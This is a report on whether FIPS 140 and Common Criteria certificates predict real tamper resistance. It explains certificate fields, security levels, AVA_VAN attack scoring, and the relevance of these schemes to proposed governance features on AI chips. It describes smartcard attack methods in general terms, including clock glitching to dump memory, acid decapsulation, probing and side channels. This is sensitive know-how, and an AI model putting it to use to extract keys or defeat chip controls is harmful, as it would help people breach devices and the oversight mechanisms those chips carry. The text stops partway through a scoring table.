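# Whether FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certification predicts real tamper resistance

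## Certificates, tamper resistance and what prediction would mean

FIPS 140 and Common Criteria are the two main schemes under which governments certify the security of hardware and software. FIPS 140, a United States federal standard, covers cryptographic modules, which are components that hold keys and use them to encrypt or sign. Common Criteria is international and covers almost any security product, from operating systems to the chips in bank cards and passports. Both work in roughly the same way. A vendor submits a product, an accredited laboratory examines it against written requirements, and a government agency or licensed body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

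Almost as soon as Common Criteria came into use around 2000, experts began arguing about whether its certificates show how hard a product is to break, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), Masaryk University's automated study of the scheme's certificates. The study cites several flaws, including ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail, that let attackers recover private keys from certified products with high ratings. These few failures could be rare accidents or signs of a wider problem with certification, and the list alone does not settle which.

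### Chips that must resist the person holding them

Most computer security protects an owner's machine from outsiders, but some devices must protect an issuer's secrets from the people who hold them, who would gain by breaking the device. A bank card contains a key that authenticates the account, and anyone who could copy the key could make a second card. Pay television is a clearer example because the operator's secrets are in the customer's home, and the customer has a motive to extract them to watch channels without paying.

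*Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes an early failure in pay-TV cards. The first cards started out enabled for every channel, and the operator sent a broadcast signal to switch off the channels a subscriber hadn't paid for. Writing that change to the card's memory took a higher voltage than normal operation, supplied through a separate metal contact. Subscribers who covered the contact with tape could cancel their subscriptions and keep watching, because the card could not record the change. This harmed the operator even though nobody extracted a key.

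Tamper resistance is how much effort an attacker who has a device in hand needs to extract its secrets or change its behaviour. A bank card, for example, has no battery to power an alarm in a thief's pocket, so its protection depends on making the chip hard to read. A chip built to resist such attacks is called a secure element.

A device is tamper-evident if attempts to open or alter it leave visible traces. For example, the seal on a household electricity meter doesn't prevent someone from opening it, but lets an inspector see that someone has. The encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* describes the property in terms of an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe, so it is of little use if nobody inspects the device.

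A device with tamper response detects an attack and reacts, usually by erasing its keys. Anderson and Kuhn's example is the VISA security module, which banks used to check the PINs customers typed at cash machines. It was essentially a safe with a microcomputer inside. Opening the lid tripped switches that cut power to the memory, erasing the keys. A service engineer could still disable the switches on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks accepted this risk because they kept the modules in watched computer rooms and controlled the engineers' visits.

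For Anderson and Kuhn, the critical question is therefore whether an attacker can get unsupervised access to the device. Fairly simple measures may be enough if not. If the attacker can get such access, as with SIM cards, prepayment meters and pay-TV cards, they assume that he can also obtain several specimens to practise on. Makers sometimes advertise such devices as tamper-proof, but engineers tend to treat that word as "merely an aspiration", as the encyclopedia entry puts it.

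### How attackers get in

Attacks on these devices fall into four families. One is the side-channel attack, which recovers a secret from a device's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. For example, a chip may take slightly longer or draw slightly more current for some key values than for others, and an attacker who measures enough operations can work out the key.

A fault attack disturbs the chip so that it makes an exploitable error. Securing Java lists changes in temperature, supply voltage or clock rate, a radiation source and a rubber mallet as ways to do this. By comparing enough of the resulting outputs, an attacker can deduce an entire encryption key. Anderson and Kuhn describe a more direct attack. A smartcard typically sends its answer to the reader in a loop that transmits one byte, subtracts one from a counter and stops when the counter reaches zero. A glitch, meaning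 a very short disturbance of the clock or power supply, can make the processor garble the single instruction that subtracts from or checks the counter. The loop then runs past the end of the answer and sends out the rest of the memory, which may include the keys. The attacker can find a glitch that works by trial and error, restarting the card in exactly the same way each time and shifting the glitch slightly until the card sends an extra byte.

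Sensors can catch some of this, but they can make cards less reliable. Anderson and Kuhn mention a family of smartcard processors with a detector for suspiciously slow clocks. The clock fluctuated so much whenever a card powered up that the detector raised constant false alarms, so the card's operating system stopped using it. Application programmers could still choose to use it, but few did, so it went unused in most of the cards. This is a reason for anyone reading a certificate to check which configuration the laboratory examined.

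In the third family of attacks, the attacker opens the chip. In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn could strip the plastic and resin from a working smartcard chip with a knife, fuming nitric acid and acetone, using tools that cost 30 dollars in a pharmacy. Fine needles could then read signals off the exposed circuits. More expensive attacks used focused ion beam workstations, which cut and redraw a chip's wiring. An attacker with one could disconnect most of the processor and read the whole memory through a single needle. The machines cost several million dollars, but semiconductor companies rented out time on them.

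These prices are thirty years old and apply to chips with hardly any defences; one smartcard vendor's marketing director claimed at the time that customers were not asking for anything sophisticated. The rental market still matters for ratings, because an attacker's budget is a poor guide to the tools they can use. Anderson and Kuhn adopted IBM engineers' classification of attackers as clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and reported that clever outsiders, the lowest class, sometimes got access to professional equipment through student projects.

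Attacks in the last family exploit a mathematical or software flaw and need no physical contact. In ROCA, Infineon smartcard chips generated RSA keys in a way that allowed attackers to factor them, and no coating or sensor could prevent that. An older case is the Clipper chip, the US government's encryption chip of the 1990s. Its designers fused secret links into it after fabrication and covered its surface with oscillators to confuse electromagnetic probes. Anderson and Kuhn had heard that a US chipmaker reverse-engineered it anyway, but the attacks that discredited Clipper exploited weaknesses in its protocol.

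### Who does what in certification

The vendor starts the process and normally pays for it. Under Common Criteria, the vendor writes a security target, which states what the product claims to protect and against whom. Vendors usually do this by adopting a protection profile, a ready-made template for the product type. The target of evaluation is the exact product, version and configuration that the certificate covers. Under FIPS 140, the corresponding object is the module. *Cryptographic module*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as the hardware, software or firmware that implements approved security functions inside a cryptographic boundary. The certificate does not cover anything outside that boundary.

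An evaluation laboratory then tests the product. For FIPS 140, the test requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 24759, with American additions in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)*. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work. For FIPS 140 this is the government's Cryptographic Module Validation Program, and for Common Criteria it is a national scheme. Janovsky and colleagues, whose data include 17 such schemes, say a Common Criteria certificate takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

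Buyers see the least of the evaluation. For a Common Criteria product, the public file holds the certificate, a report from the certification body, the security target and any later notices of minor changes. Řezník and Švenda point out in *A data-driven approach for analyzing Common Criteria and FIPS 140 security certificates* that the laboratory's own steps, tools and results are frequently confidential. They conclude that certification is mostly a one-off exercise that nobody can independently verify afterwards, and that conflicts of interest may arise because vendors sponsor the evaluation of their own products. Řezník manages government certifications for the software company Red Hat, so the criticism comes partly from inside the system. They still think certification raises product quality overall.

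According to Řezník and Švenda, Common Criteria grew out of the need for an international standard for products in defence and government intelligence, while NIST wrote its standards for federal computer systems and private industries adopted them voluntarily. FIPS 140-2, the version behind much of the published record, dates from 25 May 2001. Its replacement, the current FIPS 140-3, was slow to arrive, even though NIST had published a revised draft, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, by 2009. Both schemes are now used far beyond their first customers. Janovsky and colleagues collected the Common Criteria records and found 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones. Řezník and Švenda counted the active list in June 2022 and found that chips, smartcards and related devices made up about 35 per cent of it.

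### Three senses of "predict"

Common Criteria mainly evaluates how a vendor develops a product. Janovsky and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that if the process is correct, the product will most likely be secure. This is a loose prediction that can mean at least three things, each of which could be true while the others are false.

Certification could predict tamper resistance in the sense that attackers break certified products less often than comparable uncertified ones. Testing this requires a count of breaks in both groups and equal scrutiny of both, which is harder to get. Researchers have more reason to attack certified smartcards, which protect passports and bank accounts, than to spend a year on an obscure uncertified token. Reporting habits also distort the count. Janovsky and colleagues matched certificates against the National Vulnerability Database, the main public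 catalogue of security flaws, and found only two distinct flaws across all certified smartcards, affecting 23 certificates. They did not treat this as proof of strength, because the smartcard industry does not use the database as its main channel for reporting flaws, and they left smartcards out of the rest of that analysis.

Prediction could also mean that attackers break products with higher ratings less often than products with lower ones. FIPS 140 has four security levels, and Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, which grade how thoroughly a laboratory examined the product, not how strong it is. Data for this test are easier to find, since every product in the sample has a certificate and most certificates carry a level. But levels vary with product type. Smartcards cluster at the upper end of Common Criteria and differ greatly from firewalls or operating systems in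 what they do and who attacks them, so a raw comparison of high and low levels partly compares smartcards with everything else.

In the strictest sense, a certification level predicts tamper resistance if it guarantees that breaking the product takes at least a certain effort. One well-documented attack that takes less effort refutes the guarantee for that product, and a few such attacks would put the level itself in doubt. Testing the guarantee requires a scale of effort, which Common Criteria supplies with attack potential, a points score for the time, skill, knowledge, samples and equipment an attack needs. It also requires a date, because attack methods improve, and an unchanged chip that met the minimum when certified may fall short five years later.

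Certification could predict tamper resistance in one of these senses but not another. Suppose the expense of certification mostly drives away careless vendors. Certified products would then do better than uncertified ones on average, but the highest-rated chip might still fall to a cheap attack that no evaluator thought of. Or suppose every product at some level takes an expert a month to break, but so do its uncertified rivals. The floor would hold, but the certificate wouldn't help a buyer choose between them. A ministry ordering thousands of devices from an approved list can get by on the comparison or the ranking. Someone relying on one certificate for a device that a determined person will take home needs the floor. The sections below examine the evidence for all three.

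### Why the question now arises for AI chips

Lawmakers and researchers want to put governance features into AI chips to enforce or report compliance with rules. The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would require a way of tracking chips through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself. Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill in November 2026, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Researchers have proposed going further, with chips that run only under a valid licence and, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), with thousands of small security blocks spread through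 each chip, all of which an attacker would have to defeat. As with early pay-TV cards, the person with the strongest motive to disable these features may be the owner, who has the chip in a private building and often has thousands more. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want protection that holds against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers absolute tamper-proofing the wrong standard and would accept reliable evidence of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections. A regulator who adopted either standard would want independent confirmation that a chip met it, and FIPS 140 and Common Criteria are the existing schemes for providing this.

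## Reading a FIPS 140 certificate: what each level requires and tests

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program publishes a short certificate page online for each of the more than 5,000 modules it has validated against FIPS 140. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security announced the program in July 1995 and still run it together. To assess tamper resistance, a buyer needs only a few of the page's fields and the security policy, a longer public document in which the vendor describes the module.

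One recent certificate, number 5581 in NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program, covers the Go Cryptographic Module, a library that supplies encryption to programs written in Go. The certificate is active, has an overall level of 1, and lists physical security as "N/A". A manufacturer could use this library in a locked steel box and truthfully advertise FIPS 140-3 validated cryptography even if no laboratory had tested the lock.

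### What the certificate covers

The Go module's type is "software", so its boundary surrounds the code but not the processor that runs it or the operating system that manages its memory. A hardware vendor has more choice about where to put the boundary. It may enclose a whole appliance, a single chip or one security block inside a larger chip, which NIST calls a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem. A server can therefore contain a validated security chip while the certificate doesn't cover the wires between that chip and the rest of the machine. Before looking at any level, a buyer should check the boundary diagram in the security policy to see whether the part an attacker would target is inside.

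The certificate lists a caveat below the level. For the Go module, it begins "When operated in approved mode". In approved mode, a module uses approved algorithms under the conditions in its security policy. Many modules can also run algorithms that NIST has not approved, for example to talk to older equipment. An administrator may have to switch approved mode on, and the validation gives no assurance about a device running outside it. Smartcard clock detectors posed a similar problem, since most cards did not use them.

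The Go caveat also excludes keys loaded from outside the module. If another system generates a weak key and passes it to the module, the module will use it correctly, but the data will still be poorly protected.

The page then lists the approved algorithms, each with a link to a test record. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), these tests compare the algorithm's results with known answers. They catch programming errors but don't measure resistance to physical attack, since a chip can compute every answer correctly and still leak its key through its power consumption.

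### One overall level and eleven separate ones

The overall level condenses eleven others. The international standard behind FIPS 140-3, ISO/IEC 19790, divides its requirements into eleven areas, and laboratories assess a module separately in each:

- module specification
- interfaces
- roles, services and authentication
- software and firmware security
- operational environment
- physical security
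- non-invasive security, which means side channels
- management of keys and other sensitive parameters
- self-tests
- life-cycle assurance
- mitigation of other attacks

The overall level is the lowest that the module reached in any area that applies to it. One weak area, such as how operators log in, can therefore lower the result for a device with a very strong case. The better-known FIPS 140-2 certificate for the YubiKey 5 FIPS series, Yubico's family of small login tokens, is at overall level 2, with physical security at level 3. Someone who compared it with another level 2 product by overall level alone would miss any difference in how well the two resist being opened.

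The overall level is the minimum across the areas that apply, so physical security can't be lower than the overall level if it applies. It can also be missing, because "not applicable" doesn't count towards the minimum. Software modules can reach level 2, and Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, a summary by a consultancy that guides vendors through validation, notes that the new standard dropped a requirement for Common Criteria certification at that level. A level 2 certificate may therefore cover a sealed device or only software. NIST lists departures from the overall level in a field called "Security Level Exceptions", which matters more than the overall level for judging tamper resistance. For the Go module, this field lists physical and non-invasive security.

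The module's security policy gives details that the certificate omits. NIST prescribes its contents. For a hardware module, the vendor must describe the physical protections and anything the operator has to do to maintain them, such as inspecting seals at set intervals. A buyer who has no plan for inspections gets little from a level 2 physical rating.

### The physical requirements, level by level

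ISO/IEC 19790 defines its levels for a range of settings, from a guarded facility to an office to a completely unprotected location. At the lower levels, much of the physical protection comes from the building and the people in it, while at the higher levels the device itself has to provide it. The table gives the physical requirements for devices with a case. Each level includes the requirements of the one before.

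| Physical security level | What the device must have | What an attacker with the device faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components, in an ordinary enclosure if it has one | Nothing meant to stop or record an opening |
| 2 | An opaque cover, with tamper-evident coatings or seals, or pick-resistant locks on doors and covers | Can get in, but should leave traces |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; circuits that erase keys when someone opens a cover or door; vents that block probes; protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage | Opening a door erases the keys. Cutting through a wall is likely to damage the module but may set off no alarm |
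| 4 | A tamper-detecting envelope around the whole module that erases keys; built-in protection against abnormal temperature and voltage; protection against fault attacks | Cutting in from any side should erase the keys |

Intertek's *FIPS 140-3 is the de-facto standard to certify cryptography*, from a testing company, describes the first step similarly, with production-grade components at level 1 and tamper evidence added at level 2. Tamper resistance increases most between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 device has alarms where its maker expected people to enter, while a level 4 device must also detect an attacker who drills in elsewhere. SafeLogic, which sells validated cryptographic software, describes the level 4 requirement as "a complete envelope of protection" for modules in physically unprotected environments. In practice the envelope is often a fine mesh of conductors wrapped around the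 circuit board, with a battery to keep the alarm working when the device is unplugged. Few products reach level 4, and the best known are IBM's cryptographic coprocessors for mainframes.

The table fits boxes and circuit boards better than chips. A single chip has no lid to put a switch on, and usually no battery, so FIPS 140-2 sets different requirements for single-chip modules. At level 3 they need a hard, opaque, tamper-evident coating or a strong enclosure. At level 4 the coating must also be hard to peel away, and a solvent that dissolves it must be likely to damage the chip as well. The solvent requirement is a direct response to the fuming nitric acid that Anderson and Kuhn used in 1996. But it concerns only the material and does not require the chip to detect tampering, so level 4 means a quite different defence on a chip than on a mainframe card.

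The temperature and voltage requirements address the cruder fault attacks. At level 3, the vendor can either build in circuits that shut the module down or erase its keys outside the normal range, or have a laboratory verify that extreme conditions do no harm. Level 4 requires the circuits. Because a sensor that detects a slow change in supply voltage may miss a glitch lasting billionths of a second, level 4 of FIPS 140-3 also requires protection against induced faults. The vendor documents its protection methods and how it measures their success. Below level 4, a laboratory can pass a chip's physical security without anyone having tried to glitch it.

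The requirements in the table name mechanisms such as a seal, a coating or a mesh, but they don't specify how much effort it should take to defeat them. Buyers have to work that out separately. A level 3 rating doesn't imply that an attacker would need any minimum budget, number of weeks or grade of equipment. Common Criteria has a scale for this effort, called attack potential, but FIPS 140 has no equivalent, which alone makes it hard for a FIPS level to guarantee any minimum tamper resistance.

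### Checking a list and breaking a product

NIST's manual describes validation as "conformance testing". The companion standard ISO/IEC 24759 turns every requirement into an assertion, a statement that must be true of the module at the level it claims. For each assertion, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must carry out. For the case of a level 2 module, for instance, the assertion would be that opening it leaves visible traces. The vendor supplies drawings and a description of the seals. The tester compares them with the actual device, follows the prescribed steps to see whether the seals show tampering, and records a result. The module conforms if every assertion for its level is true.

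In an attack-based evaluation, the laboratory chooses a secret to extract and looks for the easiest way to reach it, even if that way is undocumented. A tester can combine methods, and might freeze a chip to make it behave oddly, then use what he learns to time a glitch. Success depends heavily on the tester.

FIPS 140 is mainly a conformance test, though it includes some attack testing. The manual suggests equipment for physical testing, and testers have to attack a hard coating to find out whether it is hard. But they attack the listed protection only to see whether it has the listed property. If a module meets every assertion and the tester suspects another way in, the method has no way to score it.

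Testing against a written list has advantages. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, the test methods are meant to be highly objective and consistent across laboratories. Before the programme began, each government office had to assess encryption products itself, without common requirements, and vendors had to satisfy each office separately. A written list is cheaper, lets vendors see why they failed, and screens out basic mistakes, such as a wrongly implemented cipher, that would make any physical defence pointless.

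The drawback is that the list becomes outdated. NIST published FIPS 140-2 in 2001 and accepted the first submissions under its successor, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020. FIPS 140-3 refers to the 2012 text of ISO/IEC 19790, with corrections from 2015, and to test methods from 2017. A buyer normally has to purchase both documents from ISO to see what a certified product had to do. NIST keeps the scheme current through special publications and through its implementation guidance, which it amends several times a year.

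Modules make keys from random physical noise, and a chip's noise source may behave differently when an attacker heats it or lowers its voltage. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a log of changes to the guidance, has an April 2026 entry on evaluating such sources under more than one operating condition. NIST strongly recommends this until 31 December 2026 and requires it afterwards, so two modules certified at the same level a few months apart may have been tested differently. The log also has a September 2025 entry on reusing physical security test evidence, so the physical testing behind a new certificate may be older than its date suggests.

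### Side channels: a requirement without a test

FIPS 140-3 has a separate area for side-channel attacks, which it calls non-invasive because the attacker only measures the module from outside. FIPS 140-2 covered these attacks in a section on other threats, where vendors could describe any countermeasures they claimed. Corsec's summary of the new area mentions documentation and testing requirements, so a buyer could easily conclude that a level 3 or 4 module has passed a side-channel test.

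On paper, ISO/IEC 19790 requires modules at levels 3 and 4 to meet test metrics, and it leaves the list of approved metrics to an annex. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17825 (ISO/IEC, 2024), provides suitable metrics for both levels. The contents list of its final draft includes timing tests, simple and differential analysis of power use and electromagnetic emissions, and an annex of pass-or-fail metrics.

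In a common form of such a test, the laboratory runs the module thousands of times on one fixed input and thousands of times on random inputs, records the power consumption of each run, and compares the averages of the two groups at every moment. A difference too large to be chance means that power use depends on the data, and the module fails, even if nobody has worked out how to recover the key from that difference. Passing doesn't rule out leakage, since a difference may appear with ten times as many measurements. ISO/IEC 17825 also has the laboratory measure at the module's defined boundary, so an attacker who opens a chip's package and holds a probe against the bare silicon gets a cleaner signal than the laboratory normally would.

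But NIST has not adopted these metrics, or any others. American and Canadian validations replace the ISO annex with *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020), which approved no test. A revision (Schaffer, 2021) was open for comment until 20 September 2021 and is still a draft. In January 2025 NIST added a note that it "continues to develop this publication", and its list of current standards, last updated in November 2025, still includes the 2021 draft. The log of guidance changes, which runs to 20 November 2026, covers self-tests, random number generation and post-quantum algorithms in detail but includes no new side-channel test.

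In the meantime, NIST's guidance puts side-channel countermeasures back under "mitigation of other attacks". The vendor can describe them there, and a careful buyer should read the description, but there is no common measurement for telling a good countermeasure from a poor one. The delay is long even for this field, since NIST's first draft of FIPS 140-3, from 2007, already had a section on non-invasive attacks.

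The lack of a required side-channel test may be the scheme's most important gap for tamper resistance, because an attacker with a chip and an oscilloscope would often try side-channel attacks first. A FIPS 140-3 certificate, at any level, is not evidence that a module passed such a test, though the module may still resist these attacks. Makers of smartcard chips often put the same chip through Common Criteria as well, where laboratories do attempt side-channel attacks, so the evidence for those chips is in the Common Criteria certificate.

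### Expiry and the historical list

The Go module's certificate has a sunset date of 12 November 2031. A new FIPS 140-3 validation normally lasts five years, after which NIST moves the module to its historical list unless the vendor has renewed the validation. Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* explains that historical modules keep running, but federal agencies "should not include" them in new procurements. Agencies that already own one can weigh the risk and keep using it. Revocation is harsher because the vendor can no longer cite the certificate as evidence of compliance.

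The historical list grew sharply on 21 September 2026, when NIST moved the remaining active FIPS 140-2 certificates to it. NIST had announced years earlier that it would accept those modules in new systems only until that date. Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, reported the move that day. Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, had warned vendors that they would no longer be able to use the old certificates to support federal purchases. Ryan Hurst, a security engineer who collects the public records, counted 854 modules validated under FIPS 140-3 by December 2026, out of more than 5,000 validated since 1995, so most of the modules the programme has validated no longer qualify a product for a new federal system.

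None of this changed how hard any device is to open. A FIPS 140-2 module with a level 4 envelope had the same envelope on 22 September as on the day before. An active status also does not mean that a module was examined recently, because no rule requires the laboratory to try new attacks on it each year. To judge tamper resistance, it is better to find the date of the physical testing and ask what attackers have learned since.

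### When a security patch breaks the validation

A validation applies to specific versions of a module. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a vendor's guide, advises matching the certificate to the exact software or firmware version in use, not just the product family. If the vendor changes the module to fix a security flaw, the fixed version is not the one the laboratory tested. Corsec's *Designing for FIPS 140-3* warns engineers that any modification to a validated module can make the system that contains it non-compliant.

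Federal rules make it hard to decide when to install the fix. NIST's manual treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as plaintext. An agency that installs the fix right away may therefore be running sound encryption that officially counts as no encryption. If the agency waits, it stays compliant, but its encryption has a publicly known vulnerability.

NIST has tried to reduce this problem by not requiring vendors to repeat the whole validation for every change. Its manual has separate submission scenarios for fixes to catalogued vulnerabilities, changes that don't affect security, and changes that affect only the physical enclosure. These routes still take time and laboratory work, and the ordinary queue is long. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel network module, from Masaryk University's sec-certs project, shows that the module spent at least 341 days on NIST's list of products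 under review, including 250 days waiting for the review to begin.

Software vendors face the same wait before they can ship new cryptography. Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026) uses the example of OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet relies on. Version 3.5, which added algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, came out in April 2025, and its validated component received a certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026. Even then, customers whose products have OpenSSL built in must wait for the manufacturer to release a new version, and Hurst points out that they depend on a validation somebody else maintains.

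Firmware updates can fix only some hardware flaws. If a chip's multiplier leaks the key through its emissions, an update may add random delays or avoid the faulty circuit, and the vendor then has to decide whether to send the update through validation. If the flaw is in the coating or the mesh, the vendor can't fix devices that customers already have. In both cases the certificate can remain active for the old version. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor which firmware version the delivered devices run and which security fixes the validated version lacks, since the certificate page gives neither.

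## Reading a Common Criteria certificate: scope, assurance level and attack rating

A Common Criteria certificate lists its rating for an attacker's effort only as a short code, AVA_VAN, next to the better-known evaluation assurance level (EAL), which measures how rigorously the product was evaluated. Neither means much until the reader knows which product the laboratory examined and which attackers the evaluation excluded.

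On 17 July 2026 STMicroelectronics received a typical smartcard-chip certificate. It covers a library of cryptographic routines together with the chip that runs them, and sec-certs' *Cryptographic Library NesLib-PQML 2.1 on ST33K1M5A and ST33K1M5M B04* records these entries:

| Entry | What the certificate has |
|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | NesLib-PQML 2.1 on ST33K1M5A and ST33K1M5M B04, version B01 |
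| Protection profile | Security IC Platform Protection Profile, 2014 |
| Assurance package | EAL5 augmented with ALC_DVS.2, ALC_FLR.2 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| EU assurance level | High |
| Laboratory | Thales / CNES |
| Certification body | ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency |
| Validity | Five years, to 17 July 2031 |

ANSSI issued the certificate under EUCC, the European Union's Common Criteria scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created EUCC to replace the member states' separate schemes, and it has applied since February 2025. According to *One year of EUCC*, a post by the certification body atsec, the national schemes lost the power to issue new certificates in March 2026. Buyers will still see the older national certificates, which read in much the same way.

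### What the laboratory examined

The target of evaluation here is the library and the chip. According to the record, the chip is unusable on its own and is meant to host the software of a bank card, identity document or pay-TV card. The evaluation covered no such software, so a bank that buys finished cards built on this chip needs a separate certificate for the card.

The definition of the target includes version numbers. The Infineon chip certificate in sec-certs' *IFX_CCI_00004Fh, IFX_CCI_000050h*, also from July 2026, has a name several lines long because it specifies the chip's design step, two firmware versions and the exact releases of several libraries, some of them optional. Two cards with the same chip may therefore contain different libraries, and the certificate covers only the listed releases. EUCC requires vendors to promise that any product they sell with reference to a certificate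 is strictly identical to the evaluated one.

A protection profile sets the minimum claims for a product type. The 2014 profile for security chips requires EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, so STMicroelectronics exceeded the required assurance level and matched the required attack rating. The company's 76-page security target covers threats including leakage, physical probing and malfunction, which correspond to side-channel attacks, opening the chip and fault attacks.

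The security target also lists functional requirements, which state what the product must do. Those relevant to tamper resistance begin with FPT_PHP. FPT_PHP.1 requires only that the product make physical tampering detectable, while FPT_PHP.3 requires the product to resist it. The STMicroelectronics target includes FPT_PHP.3. If a target has no FPT_PHP requirement, the vendor has made no explicit claim about physical attack, whatever grade appears on the front page.

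### Assumptions about use

A security target also lists assumptions, conditions that the evaluation takes for granted, so the laboratory does not test what happens when they fail. For chips under the 2014 profile, the main assumptions are that the companies packaging the chip and loading its keys keep it safe until delivery, and that the software on it handles secrets properly. Neither assumption rules out attacks by someone who has the card.

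Other vendors assume much more. Hikvision (2018) wrote a security target for 35 models of network camera, which Norway's scheme certified that September as SERTIT-115. Hikvision assumes that the cameras are on a local network isolated from the internet and every other network, and that attackers have "no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". It also assumes that the administrator is trustworthy and follows the manual, and that users will not sabotage the cameras. Ten services and functions, including FTP, e-mail and UPnP (which lets devices find each other automatically), fall outside the evaluation, and the owner has to switch them off. The cameras do not keep video confidential when they send it over the network.

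This left the laboratory to test the login, the encrypted management connection, the signed firmware updates and a few similar functions against an attacker of basic ability. But under the security target's assumptions, outsiders cannot reach the network and nobody can plug a hostile device into it, so it is hard to say who that attacker would be. Janovsky and colleagues infer that the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. That may be too strong, because the security target claims protections for the management connection. Still, the certificate is little help to someone who puts the camera on an ordinary office network, and it is not evidence of tamper resistance, because the security target has no requirement on physical attack. Hikvision claimed no protection profile, so no outside template limited what it could assume.

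Janovsky and colleagues treat the camera as anecdotal evidence that some vendors narrow the target of evaluation to limit what a laboratory can attack, instead of fixing the product. Assumptions can also make a certificate meaningless, even at a higher assurance level. The paper cites Shapiro's analysis of a version of Windows certified at EAL4, whose evaluation assumed a well-managed community of users with no hostile members.

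A buyer should therefore read the assumptions before the grades and compare them with the place where the device will be used. EUCC makes this easier because vendors may remove proprietary details from the public security target but must leave the threats and assumptions complete. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), the second amendment to the scheme, also requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to publish the security target for every certificate.

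### The evaluation assurance level

Common Criteria divides an evaluation into families of work, such as design documents, user manuals, the vendor's development sites, functional tests and vulnerability analysis. Each family has numbered grades, and an EAL is a fixed set of these grades. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly checks that the product works as described. At EAL4 it also studies the internal design and some of the source code, and at EAL5 the vendor must describe the design in a more rigorous, semi-formal notation. EAL7 requires formal, mathematical verification of the design.

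A higher EAL means that the vendor supplied more evidence and the laboratory checked it more closely, not that the product is harder to break. The laboratory examines only what the security target claims, so it can study a modest claim very thoroughly. Janovsky and colleagues also cite work by Beckert and others on the highest levels, where the vendor must formally verify the specification but not the implementation. A chip could match a flawless specification and still leak its key through its power consumption.

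"Augmented" means that the vendor added requirements to the bundle or raised some of them. The STMicroelectronics certificate has three such additions:

- ALC_DVS.2 concerns security at the sites where the vendor develops and makes the chip.
- ALC_FLR.2 concerns procedures for receiving reports of flaws and correcting them.
- AVA_VAN.5 is the top grade of vulnerability analysis. EAL5 on its own includes only AVA_VAN.4.

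Product lists often shorten all this to a plus sign, which can hide a large difference in attack rating. Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* (2026), the public catalogue, lists two network security products at EAL4+. The plus for Everfox Data Guard covers only flaw-handling procedures, so its attack rating is AVA_VAN.3, the standard one for EAL4. The plus for Waterfall's WF-600 gateway includes AVA_VAN.5.

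Ranking products by EAL can also mislead. BSI's *Security IC with MRTD EAC/PACE Application CardOS V6.0 ID R1.2* (2026), a German certificate, covers a chip with passport and signature software at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. A buyer comparing only EALs would rank this chip below the STMicroelectronics one, although both had to meet the same threshold for attack resistance.

EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" for AVA_VAN.1 and 2 and "high" for AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5. A product marked "high" may therefore have been evaluated only at AVA_VAN.3, two grades below the top. The EU mark must also show the AVA_VAN grade, which is more useful than the label.

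EAL has some bearing on resistance, because an evaluator who can read the design is more likely to find the weak spot. Common Criteria therefore requires design documents and source code for AVA_VAN.3 or higher. But the EAL describes the conditions for the evaluator's search, and the result is in the AVA_VAN level.

### The attack rating and its points

For an AVA_VAN grade, the laboratory looks for weaknesses, attacks the product, and scores each workable attack by the effort it takes. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out the scoring for smartcard chips, and its second version has been binding under EUCC since December 2025. The total puts an attack in one of these bands:

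| Points for the attack | The product resists attackers with potential of | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | No grade |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Every attack path that the laboratory identifies must score enough points for the grade. A chip with nine attacks worth 40 points and one worth 30 fails AVA_VAN.5, which requires at least 31. This rule is the closest either scheme comes to guaranteeing a minimum attack effort, which someone relying on a single certificate needs. These numbers apply only to smartcards and similar devices. Laboratories score other products with other tables, so AVA_VAN.5 on a network gateway does not imply the same 31-point minimum.

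The points come from six factors, each scored separately for identification (working out the attack and demonstrating it for the first time) and exploitation (repeating it on a second device).

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
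| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| | Not practical | * | * |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
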